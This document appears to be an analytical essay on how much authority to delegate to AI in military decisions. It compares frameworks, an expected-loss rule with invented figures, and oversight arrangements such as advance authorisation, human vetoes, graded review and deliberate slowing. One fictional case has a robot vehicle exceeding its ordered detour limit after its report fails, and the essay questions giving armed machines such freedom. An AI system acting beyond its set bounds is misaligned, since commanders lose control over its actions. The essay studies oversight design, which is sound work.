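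Scharre judges the possible harm to people by how much damage a weapon could do before someone corrects it. This depends on its explosive power, targets, rate of fire, range and ammunition supply, and on how soon a person can step in. By this measure, a bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs is far more dangerous than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets. Stumborg and colleagues also ask whether the system can recognise people and objects that the law protects.

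Political consequence is the hardest test for software to apply to its own decisions. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that systems unable to process context could cause inadvertent escalation, giving the example of uncrewed vessels used by a navy to deceive an opponent. Such vessels could cause escalation without firing. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes automatically sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. That is sensible, but the software has to detect that a case is ambiguous, and a system that misclassifies a situation with high confidence won't refer it for review.

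### Where the frameworks disagree

The main dispute is over decisions that can't wait and can't be undone, such as firing at an incoming missile. Ghanem's scoring rule would let a supervised machine act if time is short and the action is either reversible or independently checkable. But elsewhere in the article, he describes reversibility as the defining property of such actions. Under the scoring rule, a ship's guns could fire automatically if a separate, reliable sensor confirmed the missile. If the action must be reversible, they couldn't, because a shell can't be recalled. The inconsistency matters little for the sort of action he had in mind, such as blocking an internet address, which can be undone.

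*HAIF* sorts tasks by how well defined they are, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the system has performed on that task. It does not consider how urgent the task is. A low-consequence task can rise to the fourth tier of autonomy, but a high-consequence one can't go past the second, even if the system is mature and the result is easy to check.

Others reject weighing risks at the moment of decision. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, would let machines observe and interpret the situation and carry out orders at machine speed, but would leave the decision to a person. They call delegating that decision an "unacceptable exchange" because nobody would be accountable for the use of force. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, also insists that a person make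 the final decision. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force that a commander couldn't waive because a risk assessment was favourable.

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) argue that a decision has four steps rather than being a single act: listing the options, listing the possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each matters. The three US Air Force officers would give machines most of the work in the first three steps and reserve the fourth for people. Commanders could enter their values in advance, and the machine could then act at full speed.

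The main question is whether setting values beforehand counts as making the decision. It seems to count for a captain who expects a missile attack within the hour, because she can foresee nearly everything that will matter during the attack. But an officer who assigned points to enemy headquarters last month couldn't have known that ceasefire talks would start this morning.

### The expected-loss rule

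Several of these tests can go into a single comparison of expected losses, in which the chance of each bad outcome is multiplied by its cost. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion of this kind for choosing between a person and a machine to detect faults. In a simplified version for strikes, a commander delegates when

e_m × C < e_h × C + d × B

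Here e_m and e_h are the machine's and the person's chances of a wrong strike, and C is the cost of one. The chance that review takes too long is d, and B is the cost of missing the moment. Put another way, the machine should act if its extra mistakes cost less than the delay would:

(e_m − e_h) × C < d × B

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Missile nearing a ship | Vehicle about to leave reach | Same vehicle, hurried reviewer |
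|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's chance of a wrong strike (e_m) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Person's chance of a wrong strike (e_h) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Cost of a wrong strike (C) | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that review takes too long (d) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost of missing the moment (B) | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected loss if the machine decides | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected loss if a person decides | 603 | 18 | 33 |
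| Who decides under the rule | Machine | Person | Machine |

In the missile case, the person makes half as many mistakes as the machine but would be too late six times in ten. The machine is the better choice unless C, the harm from a wrong strike, exceeds 60,000, so the answer barely depends on how bad a wrong strike is. The vehicle case is much closer. The person is the better choice there, but the machine would be better if the commander valued the vehicle at more than 60 instead of 20, or if the person's error rate rose above 0.08.

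Time pressure could cause such a rise because it strengthens automation bias, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), although experiments have had mixed results. If hurried reviewers are wrong 9% of the time, the rule assigns the decision to the machine, so a headquarters can cause its reviewers to be removed by rushing them.

The rule also omits the option of not attacking. Letting the vehicle go means a loss of 20, which is less than the expected loss from either the machine or the hurried reviewer. With an unhurried reviewer the expected loss is 18, so the attack is only just worth considering. Holding fire against the missile would mean a loss of 1,000. The commander therefore has to risk either the machine's errors or the reviewer's when the ship is under attack, but she can usually avoid both by not attacking the vehicle.

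### What the rule misses

In the missile case, the rule would favour the machine even if it were certain to hit the wrong object, since 1 × 300 is still less than 603. This result is absurd because the simplified rule assumes that the machine never fails to stop a real missile. Sheridan and Parasuraman's full method requires the rates of missed detections and false alarms for both the person and the machine, as well as the chance that there is anything to detect.

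The table assumes that the approaching object is a missile. The answer can reverse if few contacts are missiles. If only one contact in 1,000 is a missile and the chances of a wrong strike stay the same, the expected loss from delay falls from 600 to 0.6. The person's total expected loss is then 3.6, while the machine's is still 6. The two are equal when one contact in 200 is a missile. A captain who was right to switch on automatic fire during an attack might therefore be wrong to leave it on in a busy shipping lane the next day.

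**Error rates in war are unknown.** Patriot's record in Iraq in 2003 shows how hard it is to define one. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and Scharre reports that Army investigators called this 18% rate unacceptable. But 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were millions of chances for a mistake. As a share of those chances, the errors were tiny in number. The 18% rate is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to trust a missile warning, while the rate per chance is more relevant to a pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery. Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. To show with 95% confidence that a machine's error rate is below 2%, testers would need about 150 consecutive independent trials without a wrong strike, and the enemy could still do something they hadn't tested.

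**Machine errors can repeat across a force.** Suppose 100 launchers run the same software, and each has a 2% chance of a wrong strike during an attack. If they fail independently, the commander should expect about two wrong strikes. If a single shared flaw causes every failure, the average is still two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 launchers make a wrong strike. The two situations are equally bad under the expected-loss rule, unless each additional wrong strike does more harm than the last. Few commanders would consider them equal, because 100 wrong strikes at once could destroy an alliance or start another war.

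Scharre therefore asks commanders to add up the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together. He points out that people were in the loop for both Patriot shootdowns and didn't prevent them, but regained control before more followed. A Patriot system that nobody could stop might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

Using different programs reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. He adds that different suppliers often train their models on much the same public data, so buying from two companies doesn't guarantee independent outputs. It is safer for a commander to assume that similar systems will fail together until tests show otherwise.

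**There is no agreed scale for weighing lives against missions.** DeWees and colleagues suggest that a commander might give 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two while losing two jets. If she isn't, they say, she should change the points. But a fixed score per carrier assumes that the second is worth as much as the first, and she may disagree. She would also need to assign points to a bystander's life. Lowering the penalty for a wrong strike from 300 to 80 would give the vehicle decision to the machine, and no measurement could show which figure was right. Writing the number down at least lets an inquiry see what the commander chose, which is harder with an unwritten judgement.

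**Expected loss can't override legal duties.** Suppose an important general is in the vehicle, so the loss from missing the moment rises from 20 to 200. The unhurried reviewer's expected loss becomes 72, and under the rule the machine should fire despite a one-in-ten chance of a wrong strike. If that chance reflects real doubt about whether the people in the vehicle are civilians, the law forbids the attack however valuable the general is. Proportionality weighs harm against military advantage only when the target is lawful. A commander can therefore use the rule only to choose among lawful options.

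### Ammunition resupply and sensor tasking

Many military decisions are easier than these because a wrong choice can usually be corrected. One example is ordering ammunition for artillery units, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied. Another is choosing where a surveillance aircraft points its sensors. In a scenario from Visser, hostile ships enter an archipelago and scatter. An uncrewed Triton aircraft changes its sensor priorities by itself, while a human commander decides whether to recommend a strike.

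| Test | Ammunition resupply | Sensor tasking |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually hours | Often seconds |
| Reversibility | A truck can turn round | The sensor can look back |
| Checking | Someone can count the shells | Other sensors may cover the same area |
| Tested conditions | Familiar until roads or supply points change | Familiar until ships behave in new ways |
| Deception | False stock or route data | Decoys |
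| Harm to people | Mainly to drivers and to units that run short | Mostly indirect |
| Political consequence | Usually small | Small unless the aircraft moves near a border |

Sensor tasking is a good candidate for delegation because a machine saves time and most mistakes waste only a few seconds. The reason to automate ammunition orders is less speed than the amount of information involved. Units report their stocks and forecast their needs up to 72 hours ahead. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would have Maven keep a draft order up to date, ready for a commander to review and send. By these tests, software could probably send small routine orders itself, as long as someone would notice a mistake before the ammunition was needed.

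That condition fails if a battery runs out of ammunition while covering troops under attack, because they can't wait for more shells, even if those may be only an hour away. It also fails if a truck drives into an ambush and can't turn round. The danger of repeated error applies here too, because a program that misreads the same stock report format everywhere could leave a whole corps short of supplies on the same morning.

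Sending a sensor after a decoy becomes a permanent mistake if the real ships disappear in the meantime. Or suppose the software sends the only available drone to look at a convoy when it was needed for a last picture of a building on the target list before a strike. If families have moved into the building since the previous picture, the officer who approves the strike won't know. Redirecting the drone was reversible only until the missile hit, so a commander who delegates sensor tasking still needs a way to reserve the drone for that last picture.

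## Which human-machine teaming arrangements are proposed?

A human-machine teaming arrangement sets out what the software may do alone, which decisions come back to a person, and what happens if that person is busy. It also covers details such as whether the commander reserves a drone to take the last picture before a strike. Most proposals are versions or combinations of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What people decide, and when | What the machine does | If nobody answers in time |
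|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authorisation | The bounds, before the mission | Acts within them | It continues inside the bounds and should stop outside them |
| Supervision with a veto | Whether to stop an action that has begun | Selects targets and acts | It acts |
| Review graded by consequence | Each serious case, with more people and time for graver ones | Handles minor cases and refers the rest | Minor actions go ahead and grave ones wait |
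| Shifting authority | Which tasks may change hands, and when | Takes over tasks and hands them back | It depends on who holds the task |
| Deliberate slowing | Each decision, after a minimum time | Prepares the evidence and waits | It holds |

None of the proposed arrangements has much evidence from real operators. *White paper* (2026), which covers moving civilian research into defence, describes human control as a requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It sets a target of 2029 to 2030 for testing override and abort mechanisms with real operators in realistic conditions.

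### The default when time runs out

If the officer responds too late, the system takes its default action, so whoever chose that default has made the decision. Holding fire is a sensible default for a planned strike on a building but a bad one when a missile is about to hit a ship.

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated a coastal defence system in which two drones and a ground vehicle held back from responding to an intruding drone unless the system had both a confirmed threat and a supervisor's approval for that same threat. Each confirmation expired after 10 seconds and each approval after 15. The system sent a drone in all 20 runs when approval came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmation, but in none when approval took 20 seconds.

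The late approval failed because the evidence had already expired and approval couldn't renew it. The intruder stayed in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds, so the last confirmation expired roughly 18.5 seconds after the first. That was in effect the supervisor's time limit for review, though nobody had set it directly. The researchers recommend basing the expiry time on how long people are likely to need, as well as on how fast the sensors report. A longer expiry time gives people more time but lets the system act on older evidence. A program with a fixed delay played the supervisor, so the results don't show whether a person could have judged the threat in 18 seconds.

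### Advance authorisation

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a formal version of advance authorisation in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She bases it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" after working through the mission with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators.

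Much of that work would take place in simulation, where Devitt would slow down fast systems, such as automatic defences against cyberattacks, so that commanders could examine each choice. She would speed up slow ones, such as a submarine drone on a long patrol, because people stop paying attention when almost nothing happens. The directive should cover what a system must not do and what it might wrongly fail to do. For example, a surveillance vessel might have to decide whether to reveal its position to help a ship in distress.

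She suggests nine headings for a directive, including the system's capabilities, the permitted missions, the commander's attitude to risk and the records to keep. The invented example below adapts them for a captain who expects a missile attack within the hour.

| Heading | Terms of the authorisation |
|---|---|
| System | The ship's close-range gun, with the software version that the crew tested last month |
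| Purpose | To protect the ship and its crew from missiles in flight |
| Legal basis | The self-defence section of the current rules of engagement |
| Area | Within 4 km of the ship, on the seaward side only |
| Duration | 02:00 to 03:00, with no automatic renewal |
| Target type | Missiles closing at more than 250 metres per second, if radar and an infrared camera agree |
| Forbidden targets | Aircraft with people on board, vessels and people |
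| Number | Six engagements, after which the gun stops until the captain renews the order |
| Suspension | The gun stops if a crewed aircraft comes within 30 km or either sensor fails |
| No answer from the crew | The gun continues within these terms and holds fire outside them |
| Who may stop it | Any officer on watch |
| Malfunction | The gun switches to safe mode, and nobody approaches it until an engineer has checked it |
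| Records | The gun stores sensor data and the reason for each shot, and the captain reviews them by 04:00 |
| Responsible officer | The captain, who signs at 01:30 after a briefing by the weapons and legal officers |

A fast object may still be crewed, since a low-flying fighter can also exceed 250 metres per second. The suspension rule therefore stops the gun when a crewed aircraft comes near, but this works only if the ship's crew knows the aircraft is there. The limit on engagements caps the damage from a repeated error, but it also stops the gun from firing at a seventh missile until the captain renews the order.

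Borghoff and colleagues found another reason to limit numbers. In their system, an approval stayed valid for several seconds and could release more than one mission. In an early version, each new confirmation of the same intruder released another mission, which the software assigned to whichever drone was closest at that moment. Two drones chased the same target and collided. The researchers fixed the fault by assigning each target only once.

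The medical comparison also gives reasons for doubt. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve important outcomes, because illness takes unexpected turns and conversations rarely cover enough possibilities. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that a machine can have a narrow set of functions and, unlike a patient, won't change its mind. The method therefore suits a gun with a one-hour task better than a drone that spends a day looking for targets.

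Courts also give less weight to a care directive that rests on a single conversation. By the same reasoning, a captain's signature on a standard form should count for less than one that follows hours of simulation. Devitt expects armed forces to build a library of directives, which would save work, but busy staff could end up copying last month's terms without checking whether they still fit.

A 2026 paper with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command*, by Hepworth and colleagues, proposes giving machines more freedom. It builds on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. In its fictional example, a robot vehicle must carry a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route, tells the robot to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time.

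A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The robot tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through. The robot takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. It seems the right choice for an ambulance, since waiting could have killed the soldier. But the order didn't specify what to do if the message failed, so the machine used its own default, and the 5% limit was not binding in practice.

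The same freedom would be much more dangerous in a weapon. A drone might attack outside its approved area on the assumption that the commander would probably have agreed. Broad intent therefore suits movement and rescue better than the use of force. An armed machine should hold fire at the boundary even if it loses contact. Hepworth and colleagues would also let a machine pass parts of its mission to other machines, so the bounds would have to apply to those machines as well. Neither proposal has been tested with commanders and real systems.

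### Supervision with a veto

A supervisor with a veto has to notice the machine's action, understand it and stop it in time. The veto is real only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < time until the system acts

If these steps take 3, 8 and 2 seconds, a veto takes 13 seconds in total, which is too late to stop a system that acts after 10.

A window just over 13 seconds wouldn't be safe either, because people's reaction times vary. If they are normally distributed with an average of 13 seconds and a standard deviation of 3, an operator with a 15-second window would respond in time in about three cases out of four. She would need about 18 seconds to respond in time in 95% of cases.

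Simultaneous alerts make this worse. With a 20-second window, the operator could deal with one alert in 13 seconds. If a second alert appeared at the same moment, she would need at least 10 more seconds to understand and stop that action. She would be at least three seconds too late, even if she had noticed both alerts at once.

A veto that is too slow for the first shot may still prevent later ones. If a gun fires every 10 seconds and the operator starts reacting at the first shot, she will stop it between the second and third shots. Such a veto is worth having, but it limits the damage from a mistake rather than preventing it, and the safety case should make that clear.

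*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives a cyber weapon separate scores for override and time. The override score is 0 if nobody can abort the weapon, 0.5 if aborting it depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can abort it at any moment. The time score rises from 0, if an action becomes irreversible as soon as it is visible, to 1, if it becomes irreversible hours later.

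The paper combines these two scores with three others into a weighted total, in which override has the largest weight, 0.30. A weapon with a perfect abort button would get the full override score even if the operator had no time to press it. Multiplying the two scores would give zero, which better reflects how much control the operator has.

Even when operators have enough time, their attention fades during long supervision of a reliable system, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out. An operator who notices a problem in three seconds when alert might need ten at the end of a quiet night shift. An armed force can measure this slowdown only by timing its own crews, ideally by inserting errors into exercises without warning.

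The stop command must also work when the weapon's control software fails. In simulations by Borghoff and colleagues, an automatic safety monitor told a drone to stop before it hit a building. When the drone's faulty control software had to carry out the command, the drone crashed in all ten runs. When a separate gate blocked the unsafe commands, it stopped short of the building every time. A human veto depends on the same separation, because faulty software may not carry it out.

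### Review graded by consequence

Under graded review, people give the most attention to decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. Commanders and lawyers set the grades beforehand. Software then handles the minor cases and sends the others to people with enough time and authority to decide them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules of this kind for autonomous weapons in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. If a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, one rule requires human operators to supervise its selection of targets and be able to override it. The rule depends on both the weapon and its surroundings, so a gun that qualifies on the open sea might not qualify in a harbour.

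A headquarters could apply the same idea to all its decisions. The grades and times in this table are invented.

| Grade | Example | Who reviews it | Minimum time | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Redirecting a sensor | Nobody beforehand, but someone checks a sample later | None | Proceed |
| Moderate | Rerouting a supply convoy | One officer | 1 minute | Keep the old route |
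| Serious | Striking a launcher in open country | A commander and a lawyer | 10 minutes | Hold |
| Grave | Striking a building in a town | Two analysts, a lawyer and a commander | 1 hour | Hold |
| Strategic | Striking a country not yet in the war | Political leaders | As long as they need | Hold |

Suppose 100 cases come in, of which 70 are moderate, 25 serious and 5 grave. At the minimum times, the moderate cases take 70 person-minutes to review, the serious ones 500 and the grave ones 1,200, or about 30 person-hours in total. More than two-thirds of that time goes to the five grave cases. Giving all 100 cases the fullest review would take 400 person-hours, and a staff without that much time would probably review all of them badly.

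The weak point is the grading, which can be wrong if the target is mislabeled. The database listed the school at Minab as part of a military compound, so software that relied on that label might have graded the strike too low. It would be safer to grade a strike by the harm it would do if the label were wrong. Any building near homes would then get the fullest review, whatever its label.

A ten-minute review is too slow if a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, so the system needs a faster route for real emergencies. But staff under pressure to meet a quota have a reason to label ordinary cases urgent. Someone outside the cell should therefore regularly check the low grades and the cases labeled urgent.

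The closest trial is the second radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues. It supports the principle of selective referral but provides little evidence on whether soldiers would grade strikes honestly.

### Authority that shifts with workload

A fixed division of work can leave a crew idle at one moment and overloaded ten minutes later. Under a shifting arrangement, the machine takes over more tasks as the crew's workload rises and returns them as it falls. People decide beforehand which tasks may shift and what triggers the change.

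Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of such a team. The machine's authority rises with the person's trust and with how well the two share an understanding of the situation. It falls with uncertainty about the surroundings:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust started at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the machine's authority initially grew at a rate of 0.18. If trust fell to zero and shared awareness to 0.10, the rate would be about −0.05 and the machine would start to lose authority.

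Maathuis and Cools tested the model on an imaginary hour of planning, in which an officer and an AI judged whether a cyberattack on a city's air-defence network would cause excessive civilian harm. For about 30 minutes, the AI was cautiously given more authority. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight rules could reduce that authority, which led to an abrupt withdrawal.

As printed, the model subtracts explanation quality from trust, so better explanations would make the officer trust the AI less. This may be a misprint, but if the program contained the same minus sign, it could explain part of the collapse. No real officers took part, so the simulation shows a possible danger but not how likely it is.

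A sudden handover is dangerous because the person taking over has been paying attention to something else. The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced an extreme version of this problem when the autopilot disconnected. In air defence, software might deal with 30 simple drones and then hand the officer the one track that could be an airliner. If the officer needs 15 seconds to catch up and then the usual 13 seconds to notice, understand and act, a handover 20 seconds before the deadline comes too late.

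It may also become unclear whether the officer or the machine has control. Pilots guard against this by saying aloud who has control, and a weapon crew could use a similar rule. The handover would be complete only when the officer acknowledged it. Until then, the machine would keep tracking the object but hold fire. Holding fire protects the object if it is an airliner but leaves the ship exposed if it is a missile, so the machine should hand over doubtful tracks early enough for the officer to examine them.

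Shifting authority between person and machine is usually meant to let the machine help an overloaded person. In the model by Maathuis and Cools, however, the machine loses authority when the person's workload passes a safety threshold, and the flow of tasks slows down. This makes sense for planning, since an overloaded person can't supervise the machine properly and a headquarters can postpone some work. It makes much less sense during a missile attack, when the enemy controls the flow of tasks and taking authority from the machine would give the overloaded officer more of them.

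### Deliberate slowing and challenge

In some proposals, the system prepares the evidence, but people still make every decision. The system can't proceed until a minimum time has passed, and it takes no action if nobody responds.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) attributes the usual failure of nominal oversight to haste, hidden data and institutions that reward speed over verification. A minimum review time addresses only haste, and an officer who has to keep a file open for seven minutes can still spend most of that time on something else.

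A limit on nominations is harder to evade. If each target takes seven minutes to review and a reviewer rests for two hours of a 12-hour shift, the limit should be about 85 nominations per reviewer per shift. Further nominations wait for the next shift or for more staff. The commander must then rank the targets or find more reviewers, whereas without the limit the reviewer would have to skim.

A pause before escalation could be short. In the invented exchange in a strait, country A's software fired at a crewed launcher 8 seconds before A's operator was ready to decide. A 10-second pause before that shot would have given the operator two seconds to stop it, and a one-minute pause would have given 52 seconds. But the launcher might have shot down another unarmed drone during the pause.

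The other part of the arrangement is an independent checker who looks for errors. Suppose the first reviewers miss 20 wrong nominations out of 1,000. A checker who catches half of these would leave ten, but one who starts from the same list as the reviewers might leave nearly all 20. Amoroso and colleagues partly explain this by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is. A checker looking at a target list may not notice that a photograph is missing, so the checker should begin with the sensor data instead.

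The checker also needs protection from pressure to stay quiet, because a checker whose colleagues regard every objection as a delay will soon object less. A commander could plant known errors in the list and judge the checker by how many they catch, though this works only if the planted errors resemble the mistakes the software makes.

Borghoff and colleagues cite research by Hermanns and Teubner, who found that time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, particularly on complex tasks. This finding supports giving reviewers more time, but it doesn't show how much they need or whether soldiers would use it well. Minimum review times, nomination limits and independent checkers would be fairly easy to test in exercises, since an exercise director knows which targets are wrong.

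### Extending human control to decision-support software

Most discussion of meaningful human control concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Amoroso and colleagues start from the ICRC's 2021 position on those weapons. It would require people to be able to judge whether a weapon is confined to lawful targets and to intervene when necessary, with limits on how long, where and on what scale it operates. For software that only makes recommendations, they propose a parallel requirement. The people who use it must be able to:

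- judge whether what the system claims to have detected is true
- form a considered opinion of its recommendations
- assess the likely real-world effects of acting on them
- filter its information and advice.

An officer who had 20 seconds to review a name from Lavender could do none of these four things. At Minab, a recent satellite image would have made the first possible and probably changed the other three.

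Amoroso and colleagues argue that such software needs an extra rule even when a person makes the final decision. In their view, the person is there partly to catch mistakes that the system can't detect in itself, and a signature doesn't serve that purpose if haste or pressure from superiors makes catching them impossible. They would therefore design software to slow down at high-stakes decisions and to warn users who seem to be relying on it too much. They also call for clear responsibility at every stage, from design to use.

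The proposal is sound in principle but hard to enforce as written, because it doesn't specify a minimum time, an acceptable error rate, or who would decide whether a particular headquarters met the standard. Read strictly, it would stop an officer from acting on any recommendation that nobody could check in the time available. Armed forces would probably resist that reading, although it would make the biggest difference.

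Besides a treaty or new military manuals, Amoroso and colleagues want governments to take up the issue in reviews of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and at the international summits on responsible military AI. They also call for a study of where armed forces already use AI in ways that make human control difficult. The study may be more urgent, because a government can't set useful limits on software without knowing where it is used, though much of the evidence would be secret.

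### What the organisation has to supply

All these arrangements depend on people who know how the system fails. Amoroso and colleagues say training should foster "reflective skepticism" as well as familiarity with procedures. They warn of selective adherence, in which people accept a machine's advice only when it confirms what they already believe. An officer who assumes most young men in a district are fighters will readily approve a system's list of young men. Exercises should therefore include errors that match the trainees' expectations, since absurd ones are too easy to spot.

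Logs let investigators reconstruct what happened. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, every command carries a record that traces it back through the mission and the supervisor's approval to the original sensor readings. But the system wrongly stamped each confirmed threat with the time of the confirmation instead of the time of the oldest evidence behind it, so evidence up to about two seconds old received a full new lease of ten seconds. Something similar happened at Minab, when staff entered a years-old classification into a new system. A useful log would show the age of the evidence as well as what the officer saw and for how long.

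Incident reports should include near misses, vetoes that came too late and approvals that expired. Reports limited to strikes that went wrong would miss most of the useful information. If a cell has approved 1,000 recommendations in a row, its commander needs to know whether the software was right every time or whether the reviewers had stopped checking. Staff are more likely to report these events if admitting doubt doesn't damage their careers.

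Someone also has to be responsible for the whole arrangement, with the power to reduce the number of nominations or switch the system off. Devitt argues that commanders can't be morally responsible if someone coerced them or gave them only part of the information to suit a particular agenda. She proposes that senior commanders understand every directive below them and accept ultimate responsibility for it. That is realistic for a few systems, but a general with hundreds of directives would end up approving summaries, and review would again be nominal, this time one level higher.

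### What if the enemy has no such limits?

The main military objection is that an enemy who skips these steps will act first. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct human control sacrifices the speed that makes AI useful, and that it relies on constant communication, which the enemy can jam. Amoroso and colleagues accept that the fear of falling behind already shapes military doctrine, but they see this fear as a reason to have rules, not to abandon them.

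The objection has little force for missile defence. An advance authorisation lets the ship's gun fire as fast as an enemy's gun, because the captain weighed the decision an hour earlier. Planned strikes on buildings can usually wait a few more minutes.

The hard cases are targets that move or hide. Suppose an enemy strikes 200 targets a day without review and gets 20% of them wrong, while a more careful force strikes 120 and gets 5% wrong. The enemy hits 160 correct targets and the careful force 114. But if each side has only 100 missiles a day, the enemy hits 80 and the careful force 95. The careful force is therefore at a disadvantage mainly when it has more weapons than checked targets, which is more common in the first days of a long war than later.

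These invented figures leave out the civilians killed by mistaken strikes. The law doesn't allow a force to drop its precautions because its enemy has done so. Some launchers will escape during a review and fire again, and a government that keeps the review has to accept the resulting losses and be able to defend them to its own soldiers. An agreement binding both sides would reduce the disadvantage, but neither side could easily verify how long the other's officers spend on each target.
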